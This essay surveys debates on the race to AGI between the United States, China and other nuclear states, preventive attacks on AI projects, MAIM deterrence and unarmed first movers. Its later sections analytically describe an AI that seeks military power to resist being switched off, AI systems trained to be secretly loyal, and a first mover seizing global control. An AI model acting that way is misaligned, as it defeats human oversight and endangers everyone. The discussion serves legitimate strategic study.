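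Beijing's chip policy is hard to reconcile with trying to reach AGI as soon as possible. Sun describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage in government purchasing, and electricity subsidies that reportedly halve the bills of some data centres with Chinese processors. A government with that goal would want its companies to use the best chips they could get, foreign or domestic. But a government preparing for a long contest might accept slower progress now to stop depending on a supplier that could cut it off at any time.

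### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that topped the index in that period was American.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index reported that on a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Voters mostly ask everyday questions, which many models answer well, so their votes reflect what customers will notice but are a poor guide to which model could do research or break into a network.

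Neither measure covers models that companies have not released. If American laboratories hold back their most capable systems for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the real gap is wider than the gap between released models. Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which may raise its test scores more than its ability to do anything new.

Both sides of the debate about racing can cite the seven-month gap. China is close enough that the United States might lose its lead if it paused. But China is also consistently behind, as we would expect if it were following the leader and saving money. The same gap could be trivial today but very important during an intelligence explosion.

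### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes a similar case, contrasting Silicon Valley's aims with a Chinese strategy of long-term development.

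Some Americans who tell this story probably believe it. But Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and they compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat. AI companies benefit if the story persuades politicians to leave them alone.

Talk of a race could also start one. In the first game described earlier, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. If American speeches lowered Chinese leaders' estimate from 75 per cent to 60 per cent, China would start to race even though no American programme had changed.

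Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University raised a puzzle about China's restraint at a Washington event that the think tank AEI (2025) described. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and had heard what American laboratories say about AI, he would find even a small American lead "nearly intolerable". AEI explains that Chinese policymakers care far more about the near-term spread of AI. They may not believe what the laboratories say, in which case an event that convinced them could quickly end China's restraint.

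A good first reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China's interest in AGI cannot be just a reaction to American talk of a race. China's 2017 plan already listed more general intelligence as a research goal and set a target of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of AGI as well as to its risks. American commissioners did not ask for a Manhattan Project for AGI until November 2024.

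Restraint is also difficult to distinguish from a shortage of chips. A government that wanted to race but could not get enough computing power might do much of what Beijing is doing now. It would get more out of its existing hardware, subsidise domestic chips, spread useful AI through industry and pay for research into cheaper routes to AGI. It could follow seven months behind at a much lower cost than leading, and try to overtake later. American planners who assume that China is content to follow could be badly wrong, and they might not find out in time to respond.

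The dates are persuasive evidence that China is interested in AGI, but weaker evidence that it is racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing for superintelligence in order to dominate the world, and neither the 2017 plan nor the Politburo's statement sets out that goal. The argument about chips is stronger because no public document can refute it, but it also cannot show that China is racing. At most, it shows that the United States should watch for a change.

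Some actions would be stronger evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI than any speech. It might, for example, assign the country's largest computing clusters to one project or stop companies from publishing their best models. So far it has supported the publication of Chinese models that anyone can download, including the PLA's opponents. A follower loses less than a leader by giving its models away, but a government that expected the next model to decide the balance of power would still want to keep it to itself. Chorzempa notes that the Plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to become more secretive, so a company's decision to do so would be weaker evidence than a state order.

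### The other seven nuclear-armed states

Russia, the United Kingdom, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea together own about 5,400 usable nuclear warheads, more than half the world's total. None of them has an independent company at the frontier of AI.

| State | Frontier developer | Military AI | Dependence on foreign chips and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | None. Sber and Yandex build models for the Russian market | Drones that can recognise or follow targets, in use against Ukraine | Heavy. Sanctions force it to get advanced chips indirectly, and some Russian models build on Chinese ones |
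| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet | A planned "digital targeting web" to link sensors with weapons | Heavy, on American chips, cloud services and models |
| France | None. Mistral AI is Europe's best-known developer but trails the American leaders | A defence AI agency founded in 2024, which works with Mistral | Heavy for chips, less for models |
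| India | None. Sarvam AI and others train smaller models, with state support | Surveillance, drones and decision aids | Heavy, on American chips and models |
| Israel | None. AI21 Labs builds language models | The Gospel and Lavender systems, which help to select targets | Heavy, on American chips and cloud services |
| Pakistan | None | An air force centre for AI, founded in 2020 | Almost complete |
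| North Korea | None known | State media reported tests of AI-equipped attack drones in 2025 | Almost complete. Sanctions bar legal imports of advanced chips |

These seven states are in an arms race in the ordinary military uses of AI, some of them while at war. They are not serious contenders for AGI on their own, because training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which all seven have to import. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, but anyone can call a project AGI research.

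A much cheaper way to train AGI could change this by putting it within reach of more states. For now, they can buy access to other countries' models, download the ones that Chinese companies publish, or steal others. France is arguably the most independent of these states because Mistral could keep supplying the French armed forces if an American company withdrew, though Mistral would still need American chips to train its next model.

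Britain's position is stranger because some of the world's most capable AI researchers work in London for DeepMind, which answers to shareholders and regulators in the United States. If DeepMind built the first AGI, the British and US governments, both nuclear-armed, could try to claim it.

Russia has the widest gap between its nuclear forces and its AI. It has more usable warheads than any other state but no realistic way to catch up with the United States or China in AI by itself. If its leaders came to believe that an American or Chinese AGI would soon expose their submarines and mobile launchers, they would have to rely on a partner's technology, prepare their nuclear forces to survive an attack, or try to stop the AGI project.

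## Would rivals attack a project that was about to win?

A state that was losing the race to AGI could attack the leading project before it finished. This would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, rather than a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches when it believes the enemy is about to strike. A state that attacks preventively may be in no immediate danger, but it fears that resisting its rival later would be hopeless.

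The leader could promise not to abuse its power, but it could break the promise once nobody was able to punish it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

### How a losing state might decide

Suppose a state values its present independence at 1 and permanent subordination at 0. It thinks a rival's project has a 50 per cent chance of leading to its subordination, so waiting is worth 0.5. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project for good, and if it fails, the state faces the same 50 per cent chance as before. An attack is therefore worth 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 if it does not start a wider war, and 0 if it does. Attacking is better than waiting if the probability of a wider war is below 37.5 per cent.

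A more sceptical state that saw only a 10 per cent chance of subordination would attack only if the probability of a wider war was below about 6 per cent. The limit is also about 6 per cent for a state that fears subordination as much as the first one did but considers nuclear war far worse, with a value of −4. An attack therefore makes sense only if leaders are fairly sure both that AGI would be decisive and that they could keep the fighting limited.

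### How racing could provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a rival believes, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, it will see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument published in AI Frontiers, they describe China as choosing between permanent subordination and military action.

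China might attack without starting an all-out nuclear war. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, or conceivably a small nuclear weapon, and hope that the United States would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because leaders would see them as less risky. A leading project without an arsenal might alarm its rivals less, but it would also be less able to deter them.

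A rival might prefer to steal the technology rather than attack the project, and a leader with poor security could lose its lead to spies who copy its work. Good security would make theft harder, but rivals who can't catch up by stealing have more reason to attack. Moving the whole project to one well-guarded site would also give them a single target.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The leader could keep its project secret, though they doubt anyone could hide something so large. Its rivals could believe they might still win, which requires a dangerously close race. Or its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence would mean, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader would then have no reason to race.

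They dismiss this last possibility too quickly. A government might race because it wrongly believes that its rival is racing, or because it wants to dominate a rival that is not. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will watch American AI development closely. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical government could have excellent intelligence about a project and still see no reason to attack it.

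Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence of what governments would do, because players in such a game have already been asked to take superintelligence seriously.

### When an attack is most likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper, examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The greater danger may therefore be that the winner attacks its rivals.

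The version that RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash consider most important:

- How the balance of power is likely to shift.
- How well different preventive strategies would work.
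- How much those strategies would cost.
- How inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including a conflict over excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

Rivals are most likely to attack if their leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the states behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark infers that the risk of war depends largely on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. People who want to warn governments about AGI therefore face a dilemma, because a successful warning could make war more likely.

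The finding about monopolies is plausible. A state that already has AGI knows how valuable AGI is and may have better weapons. A laggard would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of uncertain intelligence. At least one American analyst, Jacob Stokes, has proposed an attack by the leading state. He wrote in 2026 that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, even before it became an AGI. Such proposals give Chinese planners who read them a reason to fear falling behind, regardless of any theory about superintelligence.

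### Iraq's reactor and China's bomb

States have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

Conditions favoured Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The reactor was a single building in a known place, so Israel could expect to destroy it in one raid. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little in return. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use a bomb against Israel if he had one. Israel could also bear the political consequences. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid unanimously, but the American alliance with Israel survived.

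It is less clear whether the attack worked. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. This programme was spread over many sites and was harder to find, and inspectors discovered how extensive it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam more determined to build one.

In the early 1960s American officials considered whether to stop China from getting the bomb. The prospect alarmed President Kennedy, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint measures against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack its facilities without provocation. China carried out its first test the following month.

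The United States did not attack China's nuclear programme, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. One reason was that a State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power. Another was that a strike would probably only delay the programme, while risking a war and lasting hostility.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking in 1969, after its troops had fought Chinese forces on their shared border. Soviet officials hinted at strikes on China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. The Americans made clear that they opposed strikes. China prepared for war but also agreed to talks, and no attack came. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, so the Soviet Union had to consider nuclear retaliation.

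These cases fit Burdette and Demelash's variables well. Israel saw a large threat that it could remove at little risk, while the United States saw a smaller threat that it could only postpone, and at high risk. A government that believed AGI would be decisive would not see the threat as small, but it would still have reason to hold back because an attack would be risky and would only delay its rival. Today's two AI leaders both have nuclear weapons, so attacking either would be much more dangerous than attacking Iraq in 1981 or China in 1964.

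### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and a state that expects its own bid to fail has little reason to make one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in 2025 that states were already approaching MAIM, because they had strong reasons to disrupt a rival's project and the means to do it. They also recommended steps to keep MAIM stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that it is unclear where the description ends and the recommendation begins. In the comments under their article, a defender of MAIM agreed that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. On this reader's account, the paper describes large AI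 projects as vulnerable and recommends that states keep them vulnerable as technology changes.

The threats form an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains two advantages of such a ladder. The target gets several chances to back down, and an attacker unsure whether milder steps will work can try them first.

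Under MAIM, a state attacks first to stop a rival's project, rather than retaliating as it would under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't require states to know who carried out an act of sabotage, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who is responsible.

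The threat still has to meet several conditions. States must be able to see their rivals' progress and tell them which steps would provoke an attack. They must be able to hit the facilities that matter, and their rivals must believe they would. Abecassis adds that the threatened loss must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, which is a hard condition to meet if the prize is world dominance.

### Seeing a rival's progress

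States can count another country's data centres and estimate how many chips it has. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that these figures could be badly misleading, because a new algorithm might matter more than another data centre. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

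American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Arnold expects the fear of missing a breakthrough to push states towards early attacks. A state that expects its rival to attack on weak evidence also has a reason to attack first.

Espionage is an imperfect solution. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and progress might be too fast for spies to follow. Each state would also try to hide or understate its progress. A spy who can find out how advanced a rival's project is can probably also steal some of its methods, so states would find it hard to tell monitoring from an attempt to win the race.

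Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but reply that it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. States would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They argue that MAIM helps because it encourages states to accept inspections and other ways of checking what a data centre is doing. They think governments would be slow to adopt such measures without some threat.

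This is a good answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the underlying danger, but it is less convincing as an argument that MAIM would work. Abecassis finds the reasoning circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing to make a credible threat, but needs the threat to get the inspections that would provide this information. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but the rival would have strong reason to resist such blackmail.

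### Choosing a threshold

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", in which a state approaches superintelligence so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line against having a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human involvement. They see this as the most plausible route to a decisive lead, and they distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people.

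Abecassis first objects that this red line comes very late, since a state could have little time between seeing a rival cross it and facing a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this interval at months to years. If it were shorter, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

The second is that AI will take over research gradually, as each new model lets people do a little less of the work. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. If they don't know in advance when they will cross the line, a foreign government is unlikely to know either.

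Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold is, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they expect talks between governments to make the thresholds clearer over time. If talks fail, a mild act of sabotage could show that a rival has gone too far.

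The comparison is only partly reassuring. A government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it has been provocative, but one whose companies have automated another tenth of their research may think nothing important has happened. It would then see sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a rule would stop much more than dangerous research, and both governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

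### Keeping an attack limited

Even a clear red line is useless if nobody believes the other side would enforce it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt China would dare to attack American data centres. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

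Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy in support of MAIM, as an example of a vague threat that works. But if the policy deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on a data centre that the government considers vital. MAIM requires each state to fear sabotage but still be willing to sabotage a nuclear power.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. In passages that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and doubt that it would stop a determined rival. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope to survive.

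Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first charge by calling sabotage self-defence and arguing that the aggressor is the state that seeks total power. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now consider training an AI model normal and bombing a data centre outrageous, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand what is at stake. They argue that the ladder makes escalation more predictable than the unplanned attacks that fear would otherwise produce. They think rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperation. A country such as Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might prefer outright war once it had lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

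Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they don't stop the determined rival. It would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose slower, safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least know its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the original, which was that nobody would bid for dominance because everyone would expect to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that MAIM would deter such bids in practice.

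Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotaged each other's AI programmes, and both programmes continued at a slower pace. He has not yet seen even physical attacks halt AI development in an exercise, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal if states used it to negotiate. But an attacker that can only delay a project may have to threaten broader punishment, which is harder to control.

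### Moving data centres out of reach

Large data centres are easy targets today. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack showed that a state would treat commercial computing as a military target. But the fighting had already begun, so the attack is weak evidence about whether a state at peace would start a war to stop an AI project.

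Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI projects will stay this vulnerable. Developers might train a model across many smaller sites, build underground or move the work elsewhere after an attack. The state could also rebuild what it had lost. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres would be hard to put underground because they are so large and produce so much heat. They add that protecting a project against every threat would take a lot of time and effort, slowing it down in the race.

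This reply deals with burying data centres better than with spreading them out. On dispersal, the defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states could agree to keep their compute in large, visible centres even if they no longer needed to. Each state would then have to trust that its rival had no hidden centres, which brings back the problem of observation.

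Burdette and Demelash recommend the opposite. If AGI depends on huge data centres, they would disperse them, protect them and build spares, so that an attack would achieve less. In the earlier example, if dispersal cut the attacking state's chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, it would attack only if the probability of a wider war was below about 17 per cent, instead of 37.5 per cent.

Other proposals also rely on resilience. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining it with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in the race to AGI.

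Making a project resilient makes it harder to attack successfully, but may also make it more frightening. Hendrycks and Khoja would take a rival's decision to protect its project and refuse inspections as confirmation of hostile intentions. Dispersal also takes years, during which a potential attacker would know that an attack was getting harder. If it already feared subordination, the construction could persuade it to attack early, while it still had a good chance of success.

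## What is the case for a first mover without military access?

A losing state might attack the leading AI project because it fears what the winner would do. One way to reduce that fear is to make sure that the winner has no military access, meaning no strategic arsenal of its own, no nuclear-armed host state and no armed forces among its users. The case for such a first mover has four premises:

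1. AGI and a strategic arsenal together give their holder more coercive power than either would alone.
2. A first mover without an arsenal remains subject to states that can check it.
3. Rivals have less to fear from an unarmed first mover, so they are less likely to race against it or attack it.
4. People are less likely to turn AI systems on rivals, or on their own country's citizens, if nobody built those systems for war.

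Nobody seems to have published this case as a whole. Its parts come from people who were mostly arguing for something else, some of whom would reject the conclusion. Katzke and Futerman warn that winning the race would concentrate power inside the winning state, but they want states not to race at all. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which the group describes as work in progress, explains why a government could check a company but still favours a government project. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, suggest that less hostility and fewer military build-ups might make a race safer.

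In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) come closest to making the whole case. They thought that a state with AGI might use it to gain influence at everyone else's expense, and that rising nationalism made it unwise to trust any single state with it. They proposed that a special United Nations agency develop AGI as a "non-strategic humanitarian objective", with countries sharing the work as they do on the International Space Station. They distrusted states whether or not they had nuclear weapons, and expected some companies to neglect safety to finish first. Their argument therefore supports an international project but no other first mover without military access.

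### What an arsenal adds to AGI

In the worst case Goldstein and Salib describe, a nuclear-armed state uses AGI to disable every other country's nuclear arsenal and becomes the only nuclear power. It could then demand tribute from other countries under threat of annihilation, or annex large parts of the world. An AGI leader that disabled the same arsenals but had no nuclear weapons would have to back its demands with something else.

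A nuclear arsenal could also help its owner reach that position, because the disarming strike Pimpale describes is a nuclear attack. Turchin and colleagues think even a narrow AI system, built only to calculate nuclear war scenarios, could be decisive for an existing nuclear superpower if the system found a way to strike with little risk of retaliation. A company without missiles would have no military use for such a system.

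Even if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, a state would benefit from having both AGI and nuclear weapons. A superpower could use AGI to win the proxy wars that Goldstein and Salib expect, while its nuclear arsenal deterred attacks on its own territory. A non-nuclear state with equally good AI would have to consider that its opponent might threaten it directly with nuclear weapons.

However, how much a nuclear arsenal would add depends on the size of AGI's military benefits. If they are modest, combining them with an arsenal would add little. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring some military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate. If the benefits are overwhelming, the arsenal may be unnecessary. Forethought thinks a superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Nuclear weapons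 would make the most difference between these extremes, where AI can help find submarines or design interceptors but cannot win a war by itself.

A state with this much power might also choose not to use it. A summary of *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes America's restraint during its nuclear monopoly to ethical, political and normative constraints. That is somewhat reassuring about a government under similar constraints, but much less so about an autocracy or a democracy whose leaders have escaped them.

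### Who could check an unarmed leader

Forethought worries that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever runs the project has to decide what principles the AGI should follow and who has the final say when those principles are unclear. The obvious choice for the final say is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then put the project far ahead of everyone else, its board would decide what happens to the rest of the world. The board might share its power, for example by publishing the trained model, but nobody could force it to.

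Of the projects Forethought considers, a company is the least likely to end up in this position. Its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force or threaten to. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still demand access to its trained model by threatening war or withholding parts it needs to make chips. A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure because it would have more hard power and might include the whole chip supply chain.

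This supports the premise for companies, but the government best placed to check an American company is the American government, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Forethought expects the government to intervene in a private AGI project, which would produce a government project that officials had set up hastily and without other countries. That would put AGI and a nuclear arsenal in the same hands, which is what the case for an unarmed first mover aims to prevent.

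If the leader is in a country without nuclear weapons, foreign powers would have to keep it in check. Nuclear powers would have some drastic options even against an excellent missile shield. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a desperate state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place, which might cause a nuclear winter. A state could make that threat against any leader, armed or not, but it would endanger everyone else on Earth too, so it is an unattractive form of oversight. An unarmed leader would also be vulnerable to much milder threats, because it could not answer them with nuclear threats of its own.

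Any of these checks has to happen before the lead becomes decisive. According to the forum post *towards mutually assured cooperation*, people will probably recognise that point only in hindsight. Governments would have a good chance of restraining a company whose lead grew over several years, since they could see its revenue, data centres and influence increasing. They might have no chance if its AI made the same progress in a few weeks.

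### What rivals would still fear

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the model of competing AI teams described earlier, the leader's safety level is s = lead/e, where e is enmity, so reducing hostility makes the leader safer. With a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.25 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent. If enmity stayed at 1, the leader would need a lead of 0.8 to be equally safe.

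This is only an illustration. The model does not include arsenals, so we cannot use it to determine whether an unarmed leader would face less enmity, or how much less.

In the model, the follower decides whether to cut its precautions and overtake, so the enmity that matters is how much the follower would mind losing. A leader's peaceful intentions therefore don't help it unless its rival believes in them. An unarmed leader has an advantage here, because foreign spies can check whether a country has missile silos and submarines much more easily than whether it would use them. But they would find it harder to check whether an army was secretly using a company's software than whether it had silos or submarines.

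A leader could lose some of its lead and still make the race safer if enmity fell enough. If refusing military contracts cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 but reduced enmity from 1 to 0.25, the safety level would double from 0.2 to 0.4. With enmity at 0.25, the race would be more dangerous than before only if the lead fell below 0.05.

Turchin and colleagues argue that a plan to use AI for conquest would be very provocative. If an American AI set out to stop China from building its own, this might count as an act of war under international law. They compare such a project to the doomsday machine imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn, who thought building one could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. A project with no military role and no plan to stop others would give its rivals less reason to strike.

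But a rival may fear AGI for reasons unrelated to weapons. The forum essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that many people would regard even a perfectly obedient AGI as an attack, because it would spread its creator's values around the world. A theocracy might feel threatened by an AI that promoted secular individualism, and a democracy by one that promoted obedience to a ruling party. Some of the threatened states would have nuclear weapons. A first mover could also endanger every other country by losing control of its AI, as *towards mutually assured cooperation* points out, and that accident would be no less deadly if the owner were peaceful.

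An unarmed leader could therefore remove only the enmity that comes from weapons. That is probably a large part of the enmity for a government that sees AI as a way to improve existing forces, such as its rival's anti-submarine patrols. It would be a small part for a government that expects superintelligence to make all existing forces obsolete. The case for an unarmed leader is weakest for this second kind of government, which would also be the most tempted to launch a preventive attack.

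### AI-enabled coups

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI systems to do work that would otherwise need many willing people. The leaders of an ordinary coup need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to stand aside. An author reply in the comments on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* notes that an army depends on morale and trust in its leaders, and that it can mutiny. An army of AI systems that did exactly what their master wanted could not mutiny. Whoever trained the systems could also make them secretly loyal to someone other than the officers who thought they were in command.

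Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that overrode its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Choosing those principles is a problem for political philosophers as well as engineers, and a secret race would leave little time or openness for it. If nobody found an effective way to limit the people in control, Katzke and Futerman write, the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

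Keeping the most capable AI systems out of the armed forces would make a coup harder. A conspirator at an AI company would control the best AI but no army, and a general would control an army whose soldiers could refuse to take part, so each would need the other's help. If the armed forces already relied on the company's models to plan operations and control drones, a single group might be able to command both the AI and the army. Those models would also need little adaptation for use against a domestic enemy.

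The best reason to keep armed forces from using a first mover's systems is that an automated army could be used against its own country's citizens. This danger has almost nothing to do with nuclear weapons, which are of little use for that purpose. A small democracy without them could lose its freedom to an automated army as easily as a superpower could.

However, the separation might not last. A commenter on the same essay agrees that automated armies and police forces would pose an unacceptable risk of a coup as long as developers cannot reliably align AI, but expects both to need a great deal of AI to keep up with criminals and other states. A government that kept the best systems out of its army would have to accept being weaker than a less cautious neighbour.

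A coup may not need military systems. Turchin and colleagues describe a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which the first AI makes a fortune, then rigs elections or stages coups in one country after another. General abilities such as persuasion, planning and hacking would be enough for much of this plan.

Turchin and Denkenberger go further in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. A convergent goal is one that helps with almost any final aim, as money does for people. They argue that building military power would be such a goal for a self-improving AI, because it would help the AI fight potential rivals or bargain with them. They list the use of nuclear weapons among the resulting dangers. In later work with Green, they add that military infrastructure would help an AI prevent people from switching it off.

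If they are right, we can predict little about how a self-improving AI would behave later from its lack of a military purpose at the start. But their argument applies mainly to an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world. It is less worrying for a collection of narrow tools that only carry out the tasks people give them, an alternative that Turchin and colleagues also discuss.

### Could an unarmed leader arm itself?

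A first mover without weapons may acquire them soon after it builds AGI. Forethought suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm its rivals and seize resources in space. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) likewise expects that a side with a large enough lead could turn it into an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one that might include new "wonder weapons". On this view, AGI could produce a strategic arsenal, so it hardly matters who has one beforehand.

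Forethought calls its list speculative. The project's power would depend on how fast its AI improved, how long the rapid progress lasted and how much the project could do without outsiders. A company that rented its data centres and bought its chips from other firms could not build an army without many people noticing, and some of them could refuse to cooperate. Weisiger also expects the advantages of moving first to be smaller than people assume.

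Lacking an arsenal would mainly delay a first mover's military use of AGI. A nuclear-armed state could combine its weapons with AGI as soon as it had AGI, while a first mover without weapons would first need factories, materials and test sites. Other states could react or catch up if that took several years, but a delay of a few weeks would hardly help them.

This objection defeats any proposal whose only test is whether the first mover controls an arsenal today. It also weakens the requirement for a non-nuclear host state, because the host could arm itself with the first mover's help. A ban on use by armed forces would still matter, but only as long as someone outside the project could enforce it.

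The leader might also arm itself to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, rather than out of ambition. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, who contributed to the work on military AI as a convergent goal, argues that even a friendly AI would have to take over the world to do this, and would therefore have to be a weapon. The essay's author is less sure, and thinks an AI might be able to neutralise dangerous systems as they appeared and otherwise leave people alone. Turchin and colleagues mention a similar distinction between a proactive AI, which starts wars to prevent other AIs, and a reactive one, which only limits the harm they could do. Other governments would have trouble telling which kind they were facing, since both would need the ability to disable foreign systems.

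### Would someone seize it?

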